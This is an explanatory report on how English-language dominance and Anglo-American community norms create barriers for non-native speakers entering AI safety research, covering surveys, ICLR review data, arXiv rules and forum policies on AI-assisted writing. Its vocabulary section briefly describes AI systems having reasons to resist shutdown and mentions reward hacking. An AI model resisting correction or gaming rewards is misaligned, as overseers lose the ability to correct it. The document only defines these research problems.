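# English-language dominance and cultural barriers to entering AI safety research

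## How AI safety came to work in English

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Some people in the field study what happens inside trained AI systems, some test systems for dangerous abilities, and others work out what rules governments and companies should adopt. Nearly all of them publish, apply for jobs and argue with each other in English, wherever they grew up. Many also share references and habits of speech from effective altruism and the rationalist community, two movements that took shape mostly in Britain and the United States. Someone who wants to join from São Paulo or Hanoi has to deal with the language and the culture as well as the technical material.

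AI safety's use of English comes partly from computer science as a whole. Lepp and Sarin, in *A global AI community requires language-diverse publishing*, note that the discipline's 100 top-ranked journals and conference proceedings are all in English, and that conferences are held in English even in countries where most people speak another language. AI safety inherited this practice and added a subculture with its own websites, funders and vocabulary.

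### The basic vocabulary

People disagree about how much the term "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes a broad conception, which covers preventing harms from AI in general, from a narrower one concerned with catastrophes. Measuring racial bias in hiring software counts as AI safety only under the broad conception, and people who use the narrow one usually call it "AI ethics". Any headcount of the field therefore depends on which definition it uses.

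Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers train the system on examples and feedback instead of writing the goals in directly, and they can end up rewarding something slightly different from what they wanted. A system is corrigible if it does not resist being corrected or shut down. Researchers treat corrigibility as a separate problem because almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot finish its task once it stops running. Developers cannot be certain that they got the goals right, so corrigibility is a safeguard against their mistakes.

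Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it backed AI safety early. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that future people matter as much as people alive now and that there could be a great many of them, so existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) are among the worst things anyone could fail to prevent. *Story Imprinting* (2026), an experimental paper on language models that uses longtermism as a test topic, lists among the disputed questions whether it is a serious philosophical advance or "a culturally-specific movement" whose conclusions reflect the priors and interests of one community. This dispute matters to people deciding whether to join AI safety,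 because members of the movement helped build the field.

The rationalist community is a network of people around the website LessWrong who care about clear reasoning and the risks of advanced AI.

### From websites to conference papers

*Mind the Gap!* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analyzed artificial general intelligence as an existential risk. Yudkowsky, an American writer without a university post, co-founded the body now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and started LessWrong in 2009. Bostrom, a Swede and non-native English speaker, set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Like Yudkowsky, he writes in English.

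LessWrong led readers to effective altruism (EA). In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 20% of the 2,352 respondents who identified with the movement had first heard of it through LessWrong, more than through any other channel (personal connections came next, at 11%). EA and AI safety remain connected. Rethink Priorities found in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that the most engaged respondents to its 2024 survey rated AI risk more highly than the less engaged did.

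In 2016, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the earlier philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five research problems. These included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on.

Then money arrived. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, single out 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to EA and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved within the year, after his company went bankrupt, but its grants had already strengthened organizations and projects across the community. Funders and organizers also paid for field-building, meaning work that brings people in, such as courses, fellowships and events.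 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025, and credits much of the growth to active recruiting and training. (80,000 Hours is a careers organization that came out of effective altruism, so it is describing partly its own work.)

Universities have since caught up, at least in volume. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the machine-learning and AI ethics conferences it covers accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The sharpest jump was from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. A newcomer in 2026 thus has a more conventional way in than one in 2016 had, through a doctoral program and a conference paper, but it also requires English.

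### What people use the forums for

Much of the field's discussion still takes place on three English-language websites. LessWrong accepts posts on reasoning and AI from anyone the moderators approve. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team runs, has fewer members and covers only technical work on alignment. The EA Forum covers charity, careers and policy, with AI as one large topic among several.

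People publish on them because it is quick. A writer with no degree or supervisor can post an argument the day they finish it, and a good post can also serve as a writing sample for an employer or grantmaker who would otherwise have no reason to know of the author.

Forum posts also get criticism, sometimes from people with firsthand knowledge. One of the most useful estimates of the field's size is a forum post, McAleese (2025), *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In the comments, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI reported that the post had undercounted that center, listing ten people when the commenter's own estimate was about 18. A reader at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. McAleese replied to both and offered corrections, an exchange that might have taken a year in a journal.

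The same system also filters contributors. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that LessWrong moderators manually review every first contribution for quality and fit with the community's standards. Readers then vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from highly rated users count for more. This keeps out a lot of careless writing, but it also lets established members decide what a good contribution looks like. First-time writers who learned to argue in another tradition have to guess what those members want.

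### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

The 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues is the fullest outside description of these habits. They argue that several overlapping communities, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They examine four sites of activity to see how members keep the community going.

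"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four parts of the field. These are online community-building through web forums and career advising, forecasting of when AI systems will reach given abilities and what will follow, research papers, and prize competitions, in which a funder offers money for the best answer to a question. The paper argues that community-building and the production of knowledge reinforce each other across all four. For example, a forum reader might enter a competition, meet the judges, get career advice and later write posts that bring in new readers.

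One account opens with an imagined student at a research university in the United States who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds AI safety forums and takes a job building language models. Each step is plausible there, but a student in Jakarta may have no such group or employer nearby and would have to do the reading in a foreign language.

Ahmed and colleagues studied social, intellectual and organizational practices rather than language. Their method is qualitative, so the paper can show how insiders come to share a culture but does not measure how many outsiders that culture puts off. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to describe close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It identifies a risk of intellectual monoculture and proposes formal transparency rules so that outsiders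 can check and challenge the community's claims.

### Who takes part

McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked in AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Of these, 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He found the organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Only one of the 70 entries on the technical list is labeled as a group at a Chinese university, a ten-person team at Peking University. A commenter objected that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. The best available headcount is therefore probably biased toward organizations known for AI safety among English speakers.

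The best data on where AI safety researchers live come from a survey of effective altruists, an overlapping but distinct group. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. The last figure overstates the movement's reach because it includes Canada (4.8%) and Australia (3.9%). Without them, about 11% lived in Asia, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and New Zealand combined. About 7% of respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, around half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

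Rationalists may be even more concentrated in English-speaking countries. According to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with them, almost 75% of respondents to its 2025 survey were from six core English-speaking countries, though a comment is weak evidence.

In the EA survey, respondents in continental Europe were slightly more satisfied with the community (7.4 out of 10) than those in the UK (7.0) or the US (6.9). But the survey only reached people who stayed, so it excludes anyone who left because they found the EA Forum too hard to follow.

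Fellowships are the main training route. Of these, MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors for several months, has the most detailed public numbers. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* breaks outcomes down by gender and race but not by country or language, so readers cannot tell whether applicants from Nigeria or Poland do worse than equally qualified Americans.

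Surveys that recruit through academia reach a different group. Of the 93 safety and ethics researchers in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), 70.9% worked in universities and 67.8% had a doctorate or were completing one. Although most were recruited through a single international conference, the sample leaned toward Western, rich and highly educated countries.

Nobody appears to have counted how many AI safety researchers speak English as a first language. Country of residence is a poor proxy for first language. In the EA survey, 34.1% of respondents living in the UK came from another country, and only some of them grew up speaking English. The closest substitute is two small tallies that a reader made from public profiles in reply to an EA Forum essay on native speakers' advantages. Of 31 identifiable attendees at a 2023 meeting of EA leaders, 22 were native English speakers, seven were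 not, and two were unclear. On the relevant teams at three EA funders, seven of 23 people were non-native speakers. These samples are very small and cover EA leadership, but they are consistent with the essay's argument.

### Four separate barriers

The term "language barrier" tends to cover four separate problems. A person can face any one of them without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

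Skill in English is the most obvious barrier. In *The Privilege of Native English Speakers*, a French co-director of EA Switzerland writes that non-native speakers sound less convincing and so find it harder to get hired and heard. This is personal testimony, though researchers in other sciences have measured comparable disadvantages. One commenter accepted the description but didn't see a problem, arguing that English communication is among the most critical skills for most professional EA jobs, and that the scarcity of short people in basketball doesn't mean there is a problem with basketball. Another reader doubted this, guessing that academics and startup founders need English about as much and are more linguistically diverse. The basketball comparison also assumes that the work itself requires strong English, which is true of writing policy briefs in Washington but much less clear for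 proving a theorem about corrigibility.

Even a researcher with excellent English may lack established terms for AI safety in their native language if they learned the subject entirely in English. They may then struggle to teach a class or brief a ministry at home. In a 2025 study of philosophers by Peters and co-authors, 88% of the non-native English speakers who responded said that extensive use of English had reduced their ability to discuss philosophy in their native language. The effect could well be stronger in AI safety, whose terms are newer than most of philosophy's, but no one has measured it.

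The style of argument in AI safety can be a barrier even for native English speakers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes an October 2026 event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. One condition discussed there was that an AI system resulting from repeated self-improvement should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. According to the paper, academics were averse to such speculation because earlier overpromising had given AI researchers a bad name and taught them to prefer rigorous results. Readers in the AI safety community can also struggle with academic writing. When someone posted the introduction of the study by Ahmed and colleagues on LessWrong, a reader complained of large blocks of text and could not find the main point. The introduction laid out its framework before its findings, which is ordinary in the social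 sciences.

The last barrier is a lack of acquaintances in the field. Where people rely on trust and reputation, a stranger's work takes more effort to judge. Someone told the French author that a Swiss project was hard to assess because they did not know how selective it was, while they had a much better sense of this for projects in the United States. Better English would not have helped, since the missing information was about Switzerland. One way to become known is to spend time in the same building as people who already are, and the fellowships offer this. MATS's *Summer 2025* page describes day-to-day interaction with the cohort as a core part of the program, which takes place in person in Berkeley and London, with most fellows in Berkeley.

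## Reading, writing and being reviewed in English

Nobody appears to have measured how much extra time AI safety researchers spend because they work in a second language. The closest evidence comes from ecology. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda et al., 2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, all of whom had published at least one first-author paper in English. It used a published index to classify English proficiency as low in Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal and moderate in Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine, and compared these groups with native English speakers from Britain and Nigeria. Each group included richer and poorer countries so that the effects of national income would not be mistaken for those of English proficiency.

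The survey ran in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Respondents reported how long they had spent on the last paper they read, the last one they wrote and the last talk they prepared, which is easier to recall than an average. The comparisons below of reading, writing and rejection include only people who had published just one paper in English.

| | Moderate-proficiency countries | Low-proficiency countries | Native speakers |
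|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper (median) | 46.6% | 90.8% | baseline |
| Extra time to write a first draft (median) | 50.6% | 29.8% | baseline |
| Extra time to prepare a talk (median) | 93.7% | 38.0% | baseline |
| Have had a paper rejected over its English | 38.1% | 35.9% | 14.4% |
| Often or always asked to improve the English in revision | 42.5% | 42.6% | 3.4% |

The pattern is clearest for reading, where the gap grows as English proficiency falls. For writing and talks the order reverses, which is hard to explain by skill in English alone. Selection may be part of the reason. Amano and colleagues suspect that in poorer countries only people who could afford schooling in English became researchers.

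Non-native speakers also estimated how long the same tasks would have taken them in their first language. For reading and writing, their estimates were shorter than the times native speakers needed in English, so they do not seem to be slower workers in general. But these estimates are guesses about papers that don't exist in Japanese or Nepali. The rejection figures are also self-reported, and an author can't always tell whether a paper was rejected for its English or its science.

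Among early-career researchers from Japan and Spain, about 30% often or always avoided English-language conferences because they lacked confidence in their English, and about half avoided giving talks. Both countries are rich, so travel costs are a less likely explanation.

### A reading list of 100 papers

Someone trying to enter AI safety probably starts by reading. Amano and colleagues estimate that readers from countries with low English proficiency need about 40 minutes more per paper than native speakers, and those from moderate-proficiency countries about 21 minutes more. Combined with the percentages, these figures imply that a native speaker takes about 45 minutes.

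A newcomer who is a native English speaker would need roughly 75 hours, or 11 seven-hour working days, to read 100 papers before applying for a fellowship. A newcomer from Spain or Bolivia would need five more days, and one from Japan or Bangladesh almost ten more, for a total of about four weeks of full-time reading instead of two.

This extrapolation from ecology could overstate or understate the gap. The real gap may be larger because the respondents had all published in English already, which many newcomers have not. But it may also be smaller, because a newcomer in 2026 can ask a language model to translate or explain a difficult passage, whereas few of the researchers surveyed in 2021 used machine translation much.

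*Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* (Ramírez-Castañeda, 2020), an earlier and much smaller study, gives a better idea of the financial cost. It surveyed 49 Colombian biologists who had a doctorate or were working on one. They estimated that a paper took them 211 hours to write in English and 115 in Spanish. Nearly all (94%) had asked someone to edit their English as a favor, and 59% had paid for editing. Publishers' editing and translation services cost between a quarter and a half of a month's doctoral salary per article. Respondents from wealthier families tended to have better English, so the people most likely to need these services were also less able to afford them.

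The Colombians understood scientific terms and figures about as well in English as in Spanish. What suffered was their comprehension of the text as a whole. If the same is true of AI safety, a glossary would help less than one might expect, because the difficulty lies mostly in the prose between the technical terms. (81% also preferred writing directly in English to translating from Spanish, though Ramírez-Castañeda suspects that some of this preference is really obligation.)

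### Peer review at ICLR

For *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) collected 76,453 reviews of 20,827 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from 2018 to 2024. ICLR is a leading machine-learning conference that also publishes work on AI safety. It is unusually easy to study because it makes every review public, including reviews of rejected papers. Reviewers do not see the authors' names.

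To find criticism of the writing in the reviews, Lepp and Smith trained two language models on a set of ICLR reviews that computer science graduate students had already labeled sentence by sentence. One model classifies whether a sentence praises or criticizes the paper. The other identifies which of six qualities the sentence concerns: clarity, accuracy, novelty, thoroughness, consistency or replicability. A critical sentence counts against clarity if it questions whether the paper is clear, well written and well structured. The average review had 29 sentences, of which about two criticized clarity and fewer than one praised it.

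The conference doesn't record first languages, so Lepp and Smith took the country of each author's earliest listed institution and checked whether Stanford would require applicants from there to take the TOEFL, an English test. This is a crude measure. Germany and Brazil count as test-required countries and Singapore does not, and a British researcher whose earliest listed institution was in Berlin would count as coming from a country where English is less widely spoken. For each paper, they calculated the share of authors from test-required countries and estimated how reviews varied with that share, holding constant the length of the review and what it said about novelty, accuracy and other qualities of the paper.

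Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, papers with more authors from test-required countries received lower ratings, more criticism of their clarity and less praise for it. The same was true of papers from Asia as a whole and from China in particular.

The differences Lepp and Smith report are small, with coefficients of only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. If the author shares are also in standard deviations, as seems likely from the size of the coefficients, a paper whose authors all came from Asian institutions scored a little under a fifth of a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than a similar paper with no such authors. That difference would rarely get a strong paper rejected, but it could decide the outcome for a borderline one.

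After November 2022, the same conversion gives a gap of about 0.07 points. For test-required countries, the coefficient for criticism of clarity fell from 0.022 to 0.011, and the rating penalty fell from 0.042 to 0.026. Lepp and Smith call the change muted because the margins of error before and after overlap for most groups. The overlap does make the change uncertain, but the estimates themselves fell by roughly 40 to 50%. Papers from China saw the biggest improvement. Their rating penalty nearly disappeared, though reviewers still praised their clarity less often. These results don't show that ChatGPT caused the change. Reviewers may have begun using it too, which would alter the reviews even if the papers' writing stayed the same.

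The papers from test-required countries may really have been harder to read, in which case the reviewers described them correctly. The statistics can't settle this because nobody compared two versions of the same paper. But some reviewers commented on the authors as well as the text. One reviewer complained of English mistakes and added that "a proficient English speaker should correct them."

### What the 14 interviewees said

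Lepp and Smith also interviewed 13 ICLR authors and reviewers whose first language was not English, and one area chair (a senior organizer who oversees reviewers). Several said that, when reviewing, they took missing plurals, wrong tenses and long, clumsy sentences as signs of a non-native author, and took non-native authorship as a sign of weaker science. One reviewer from China graded papers more harshly when he thought they were also from China, because elite Chinese universities require a certain level of English and he felt the authors should have known better.

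ChatGPT removed the grammatical errors, but the interviewees now took words such as "delve" and flowery phrasing as signs that an author had used ChatGPT, which in turn suggested a non-native speaker. One reviewer said that AI-sounding prose lowered her trust in a paper, then realized that she had just said the same about grammatical mistakes: "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" Authors knew that reviewers thought this way, so they used ChatGPT to fix their English and then edited out whatever sounded like it.

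In the interviews, some students also said that supervisors and senior colleagues used to rewrite drafts with them, but now give high-level comments and leave the grammar to ChatGPT. These students get cleaner papers but less of their colleagues' time, a loss that the review data would miss.

Lepp and Smith acknowledge that a sample of 14 volunteers can't show how common any of this is. They recruited on Slack and X, and people with strong feelings about language were probably more likely to reply.

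A later experiment did compare versions of the same paper, but with AI reviewers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, once in a style typical of native writers and once in a style typical of non-native writers. Both versions were grammatical and kept the scientific content. Six language models then reviewed them, and the style made only a small difference, which varied from model to model.

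Confidence mattered far more. When the researchers rewrote the papers to sound more certain or more cautious, the AI reviewers consistently favored the certain ones. The cautious versions had about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, against fewer than two in the originals, so the contrast was fairly extreme. Still, this could hurt non-native writers indirectly, since linguists have found that they signal certainty differently from native writers. (The subject of a paper can count against it as well: in natural language processing, according to *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), 14.79% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language showed bias, against 0.37% for papers on English.)

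### Have language models closed the gap?

If writing in English is what holds people back, a tool that writes good English should help them most. The largest studies mostly support this. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They used statistical signs of AI writing in the abstracts to date each author's first use of it, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no such signs.

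Output rose for every group. The increase ranged from 43% to 89%, depending on the preprint server, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a rough guide to first language. The study also can't prove that the tools caused the increase, because someone who is about to have a productive year may also be more likely to try a new tool.

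Biomedicine shows a similar pattern. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the text in over two million papers was AI-generated. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of AI-generated sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. Scientists who took up AI writing more also tended to publish slightly more, and this link was stronger in non-English-speaking countries. Liu and colleagues call the resulting convergence in output modest.

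The evidence is less encouraging in computer science, the discipline closest to AI safety. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kwon and Yang, who found that computer science publications grew after ChatGPT but the gap between native and non-native English speakers did not close. Kusumegi and colleagues' productivity analysis can't confirm or contradict this finding, because they excluded core AI subfields to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the results.

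Producing more papers doesn't guarantee that they will be taken seriously. Before language models, complex, polished prose was a rough sign of good work, and preprints with more complex writing were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Kusumegi and colleagues found that this relationship reversed for AI-assisted papers, with more complex writing linked to a lower chance of peer-reviewed publication. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. Non-native speakers have therefore gained access to polished English at about the time it stopped helping much. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and institution, which would disadvantage newcomers from universities that the editors don't know.

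The new style may also affect readers. In *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025), Lin, Zhao and colleagues examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became denser and sentence structure simpler, especially in papers by non-native speakers. To test whether language models were responsible, they had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020, and the same changes appeared. Longer words and simpler sentences could make a paper harder or easier for a second-language reader, and the study did not measure reading times. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025), a study of 5.6 million papers by authors in non-English-speaking countries, presents evidence that their writing is moving toward American usage.

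### arXiv's language rule

Translation software has also changed what publishers feel they can require. Most AI papers appear first on arXiv, a free preprint server. Until February 11, 2026, authors could post a paper there in any language with an English abstract. Since then, arXiv has required papers to be in English or accompanied by a full English translation. Feder (2026) reports in *Physics Today* that about 1% of submissions were in languages other than English, which is about 240 papers a month at a rate of 24,000 submissions.

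arXiv's administrators gave two reasons. Around 300 volunteer moderators check submissions for suitability, often in well under a minute each, and they can't judge papers that they can't read. English papers also reach more people. Free translation software tipped the decision, since it let arXiv ask for a translation without expecting authors to pay for one. Machine translations are acceptable as long as they are faithful to the original.

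More than 45 people, many of them French mathematicians, objected in the comments on the announcement. One complaint was that the rule treats other languages as second-class. According to the blog idrissi.eu, the English version must also come first, so a reader may see a rough machine translation before the careful French original. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, expects to revisit the rule in a couple of years and does not think it will be permanent, because arXiv may eventually be able to translate papers on request. SSRN, a preprint server for law and the social sciences and so a natural place for AI policy papers, is stricter. According to its help page, *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?*, it has refused non-English papers since December 2025, even with an English abstract.

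The arXiv rule makes little difference to AI safety papers, since nearly all of them are already in English. A second rule matters more to authors who rely on AI for their English. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv can suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist. Awkward machine English would not be enough, since arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" of fabrication. But authors are responsible for checking text in a language they may read slowly, and they can get into trouble if a translation tool alters a citation without their noticing. The forums have their own rules on AI-assisted writing.

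### Who pays for a shared language

A common language saves researchers effort, and in science that language is English. If ten researchers with ten different first languages each wanted to read all the others in the original, each would have to learn nine languages, which is ninety rounds of language learning in total. If they all use one member's first language, nine people learn one language each and the tenth learns none.

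In *Science over language*, a 2024 editorial in a critical care journal, González-Dambrauskas, Salluh and colleagues ask readers to imagine that every prestigious journal accepted only Mandarin. An American doctor would then have to write the paper and answer the reviewers in Mandarin. Mandarin would save as much effort overall as English does, so the argument is about who should bear the burden of a common language, not whether to have one. They ask reviewers to judge the science and leave the grammar to copy editors.

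Amano and colleagues also accept that English has helped science advance, and they want universities, journals, funders and conferences to provide language support and to take the extra work into account when they evaluate researchers. Lepp and Smith go further and recommend more publishing and conferences in other languages.

Their own interviews show how hard that would be. Most interviewees associated computer science papers in other languages with lower quality. One had written up a project in Spanish and doubted that anyone, including their advisers, had read it. Another went to a lecture in their first language, got lost and went back to English. As long as readers use English, an author who switches languages loses an audience and gains little, so persuading authors one at a time is unlikely to work.

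### How much carries over from ecology

Amano and colleagues warn that their figures may not hold in other disciplines. The size of the gap probably depends on how much a field teaches in English and relies on international collaboration, and AI research does a great deal of both. People in AI may therefore cope better, or those who couldn't cope may have left before anyone surveyed them.

The reading gap seems the most likely to hold in AI safety, at least in direction, because reading a technical paper in a second language is much the same task in both fields. The rejection figures are a weaker guide, since AI safety researchers can publish on forums without peer review. For those who submit to conferences, the ICLR data are more relevant and point to a smaller penalty than the ecologists' accounts suggest.

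Ecology's most useful lessons may be about spoken English. Over 65% of early-career researchers from countries with low English proficiency told Amano and colleagues that they often or always struggled to explain their work confidently at conferences in English. The extra time they needed to prepare a talk also did not shrink as their careers went on. A language model can help edit a draft, but it is much less help in following a fast group conversation over lunch at a fellowship in Berkeley.

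## Forum rules on writing with AI help

Newcomers can now use language models to improve the English in forum posts that might get them noticed. But LessWrong and the EA Forum have rules on what these models may write, because their moderators receive a lot of poor AI-generated text. These rules are hardest on newcomers with good ideas but weak English.

### LessWrong's 2025 policy

By late March 2025, LessWrong had a written policy on text from language models. First-time writers could not include any AI-generated text in their submissions. Established users could use a model as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value beyond what it produced and vouched for everything in the result.

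The policy suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes for a 1,000-word post. Writers had to leave out anything they couldn't verify and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. They could put AI text in a labeled collapsible section if the post made sense without it, and they could quote AI output when that output was the subject.

LessWrong's moderators later wrote that the condition about style had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones.

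In the comments on the 2025 policy, a moderator said there were four or five AI-written posts a day, most of them plainly worse than what people wrote themselves. Raemon, a moderator giving a personal view, compared some of the AI text to the bottom quarter of what was already on the site. The moderators let that bottom quarter through mainly because checking it properly would take too long, and they didn't want much more of it. Another moderator described having a few minutes to judge each new user and relying on stylistic cues.

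### A removed comment

In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a LessWrong user who had scored over 90 out of 120 on the TOEFL reported that the site had removed one of their comments as AI-generated. The comment drew on psychology and the user's own cross-cultural experience to discuss why people idealize foreign cultures, and the user had asked a language model to check its grammar and phrasing before posting it.

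The user agreed with the aim of the policy but thought it assumed a native speaker who asks a model for ideas and then rewrites them. Many non-native speakers draft their own ideas and use the model only to make the draft readable. The user complained that a weak post by a native speaker can stay up because it sounds human, while a thoughtful one by a non-native speaker is removed because its English is too clean. Avoiding this was exhausting, because it meant writing a draft, running it through a model, taking out whatever sounded too smooth, and sometimes putting non-native quirks back in.

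Several readers were sympathetic. One called the rules unfair, whether or not they were justified, saying few people can avoid reading broken English as a sign of weaker thinking. Another, also a non-native speaker, found the removed comment normal and quite smart. A professional editor found AI-sounding prose more off-putting than slightly broken English and suggested asking the model only to fix typos.

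A moderator gave a longer answer to a similar complaint under the policy itself, accepting that non-native speakers may have gained something from language models that native speakers didn't. But the moderator didn't think this made the rule wrong, since at worst it returned everyone to the situation before ChatGPT. The moderator also argued that AI prose was often so unpleasant that people stopped reading, even when the ideas were the author's own, and that moderators already struggling to vet submissions would have to decide who qualified for an exemption. In the same discussion, someone asked about mental disabilities and was told that LessWrong makes no exceptions, including for people writing in a second language, because the reason for using a model doesn't improve the text.

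The workload argument is the hardest to answer, because moderators see only the finished text, and a careful draft polished by a model can look much like the output of a one-line prompt. But a rule justified by the average submission will exclude some good comments, and the one about foreign cultures may have been one of them.

One non-native speaker sided with the moderators and asked the complainant not to speak for all non-native speakers. The commenter said writers could risk a few grammar mistakes or ask a person to read their draft. The commenter was also much less wary of using AI in their native language than in English.

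That last remark makes sense if the danger is a change in meaning, which is easier to notice in one's first language. The people who gain most from an AI editor are often the least able to check its work. In the complaint, for example, when a model changed a sentence and the meaning still looked accurate, the writer tended to assume that the model was right and the original wasn't native enough.

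### The author's own testimony

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, by the LessWrong user TsviBT (2025), gives the fullest argument for the rules. Readers assume that someone who asserts something in public believes it for good reason, will answer questions about it and will lose some reputation if it turns out to be wrong. According to TsviBT, nobody stands behind AI text in this way, so a reader who treats it as someone's view is not interacting with anyone. This would be true even if a person had happened to write exactly the same words.

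TsviBT does not want to drive away people who write badly, and asks those who struggle to express something interesting to share their own text, even when it is literally incorrect. A reader may be able to work out what they meant from the original wording, but a model that tidies it up may remove the clues.

This is a good argument against publishing a generated essay as one's own, but a weaker one against using AI to check grammar. Someone who uses a model to correct verb endings still holds the beliefs in the text and can answer questions about them. TsviBT partly allows for this, writing that the objection gets weaker the more a person changes the AI's text.

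It is also unclear whether readers reward rough but authentic prose. A user commenting on LessWrong's 2025 policy compared two of their own comments in the same thread. The one written with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model, had 13 upvotes, and the one written alone had one. A moderator preferred the one written alone and thought the other might have earned a warning. Two comments are weak evidence, but the ICLR interviews also found that grammatical mistakes made reviewers think less of the science.

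### The 2026 revision

LessWrong rewrote the policy in 2026 and announced it together with a new editor for writing posts. The new version defines "LLM output" (LLM stands for large language model), which covers three kinds of text:

- text that a model wrote entirely
- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited
- text that a model wrote and a person then edited

Text written by a model must go into a marked block that names the model, or into a collapsible section that contains nothing else. This rule doesn't cover text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited, or a person's own account of facts and arguments they found with a model's help.

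One moderator counted changing a few scattered sentences as light editing and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs as heavy editing, with the boundary somewhere in between. The distinction helps non-native writers, who can now accept grammar corrections without hiding them. The new editor also lets a model leave comments and suggested changes on a draft, which the writer can accept or reject one at a time. But the definition does not mention translation, so under a strict reading, a model's English translation of a Vietnamese draft is model-written text and belongs in a block.

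Enforcement became stricter at the same time. Software now rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, including those by established users, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold. They also warned newcomers that a first post made up largely of AI blocks would probably not be approved.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, objected to the new rule. He often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. Four of his popular posts seemed to need AI blocks under the rule, and he said he would have broken it or published elsewhere. The moderators replied that all four were fine and would not have set off the detector.

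Nanda then asked whether authors could declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. One moderator did not trust people to judge this correctly, especially the new users who make this claim about poor posts every day. The moderator was willing to let people ask for permission before publishing, but newcomers who ask have no record of good posts to point to.

### The EA Forum's scans and labels

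The EA Forum chose a more permissive rule. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, describe it as a middle course between banning AI text and leaving everything to readers' votes. The first version, from May 7, asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. Its examples of good use include non-native speakers asking a model to find grammatical problems and fix them, or letting it redraft the whole post and disclosing this in a note.

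The forum's disclosure rule lasted eight weeks. Some authors who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary notices. Others posted low-effort AI text and claimed in the notice that they had edited it substantially. Since July 3, the forum has scanned every new post with Pangram, a commercial AI detector, and automatically labeled those that Pangram classifies as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written.

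Authors can see the label while the post is still a draft and can dispute it with the moderators. The forum doesn't label comments, and it has set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing stay unlabeled. Low-quality posts may lose their place on the front page, and the moderators consider nearly all fully AI-written posts low quality.

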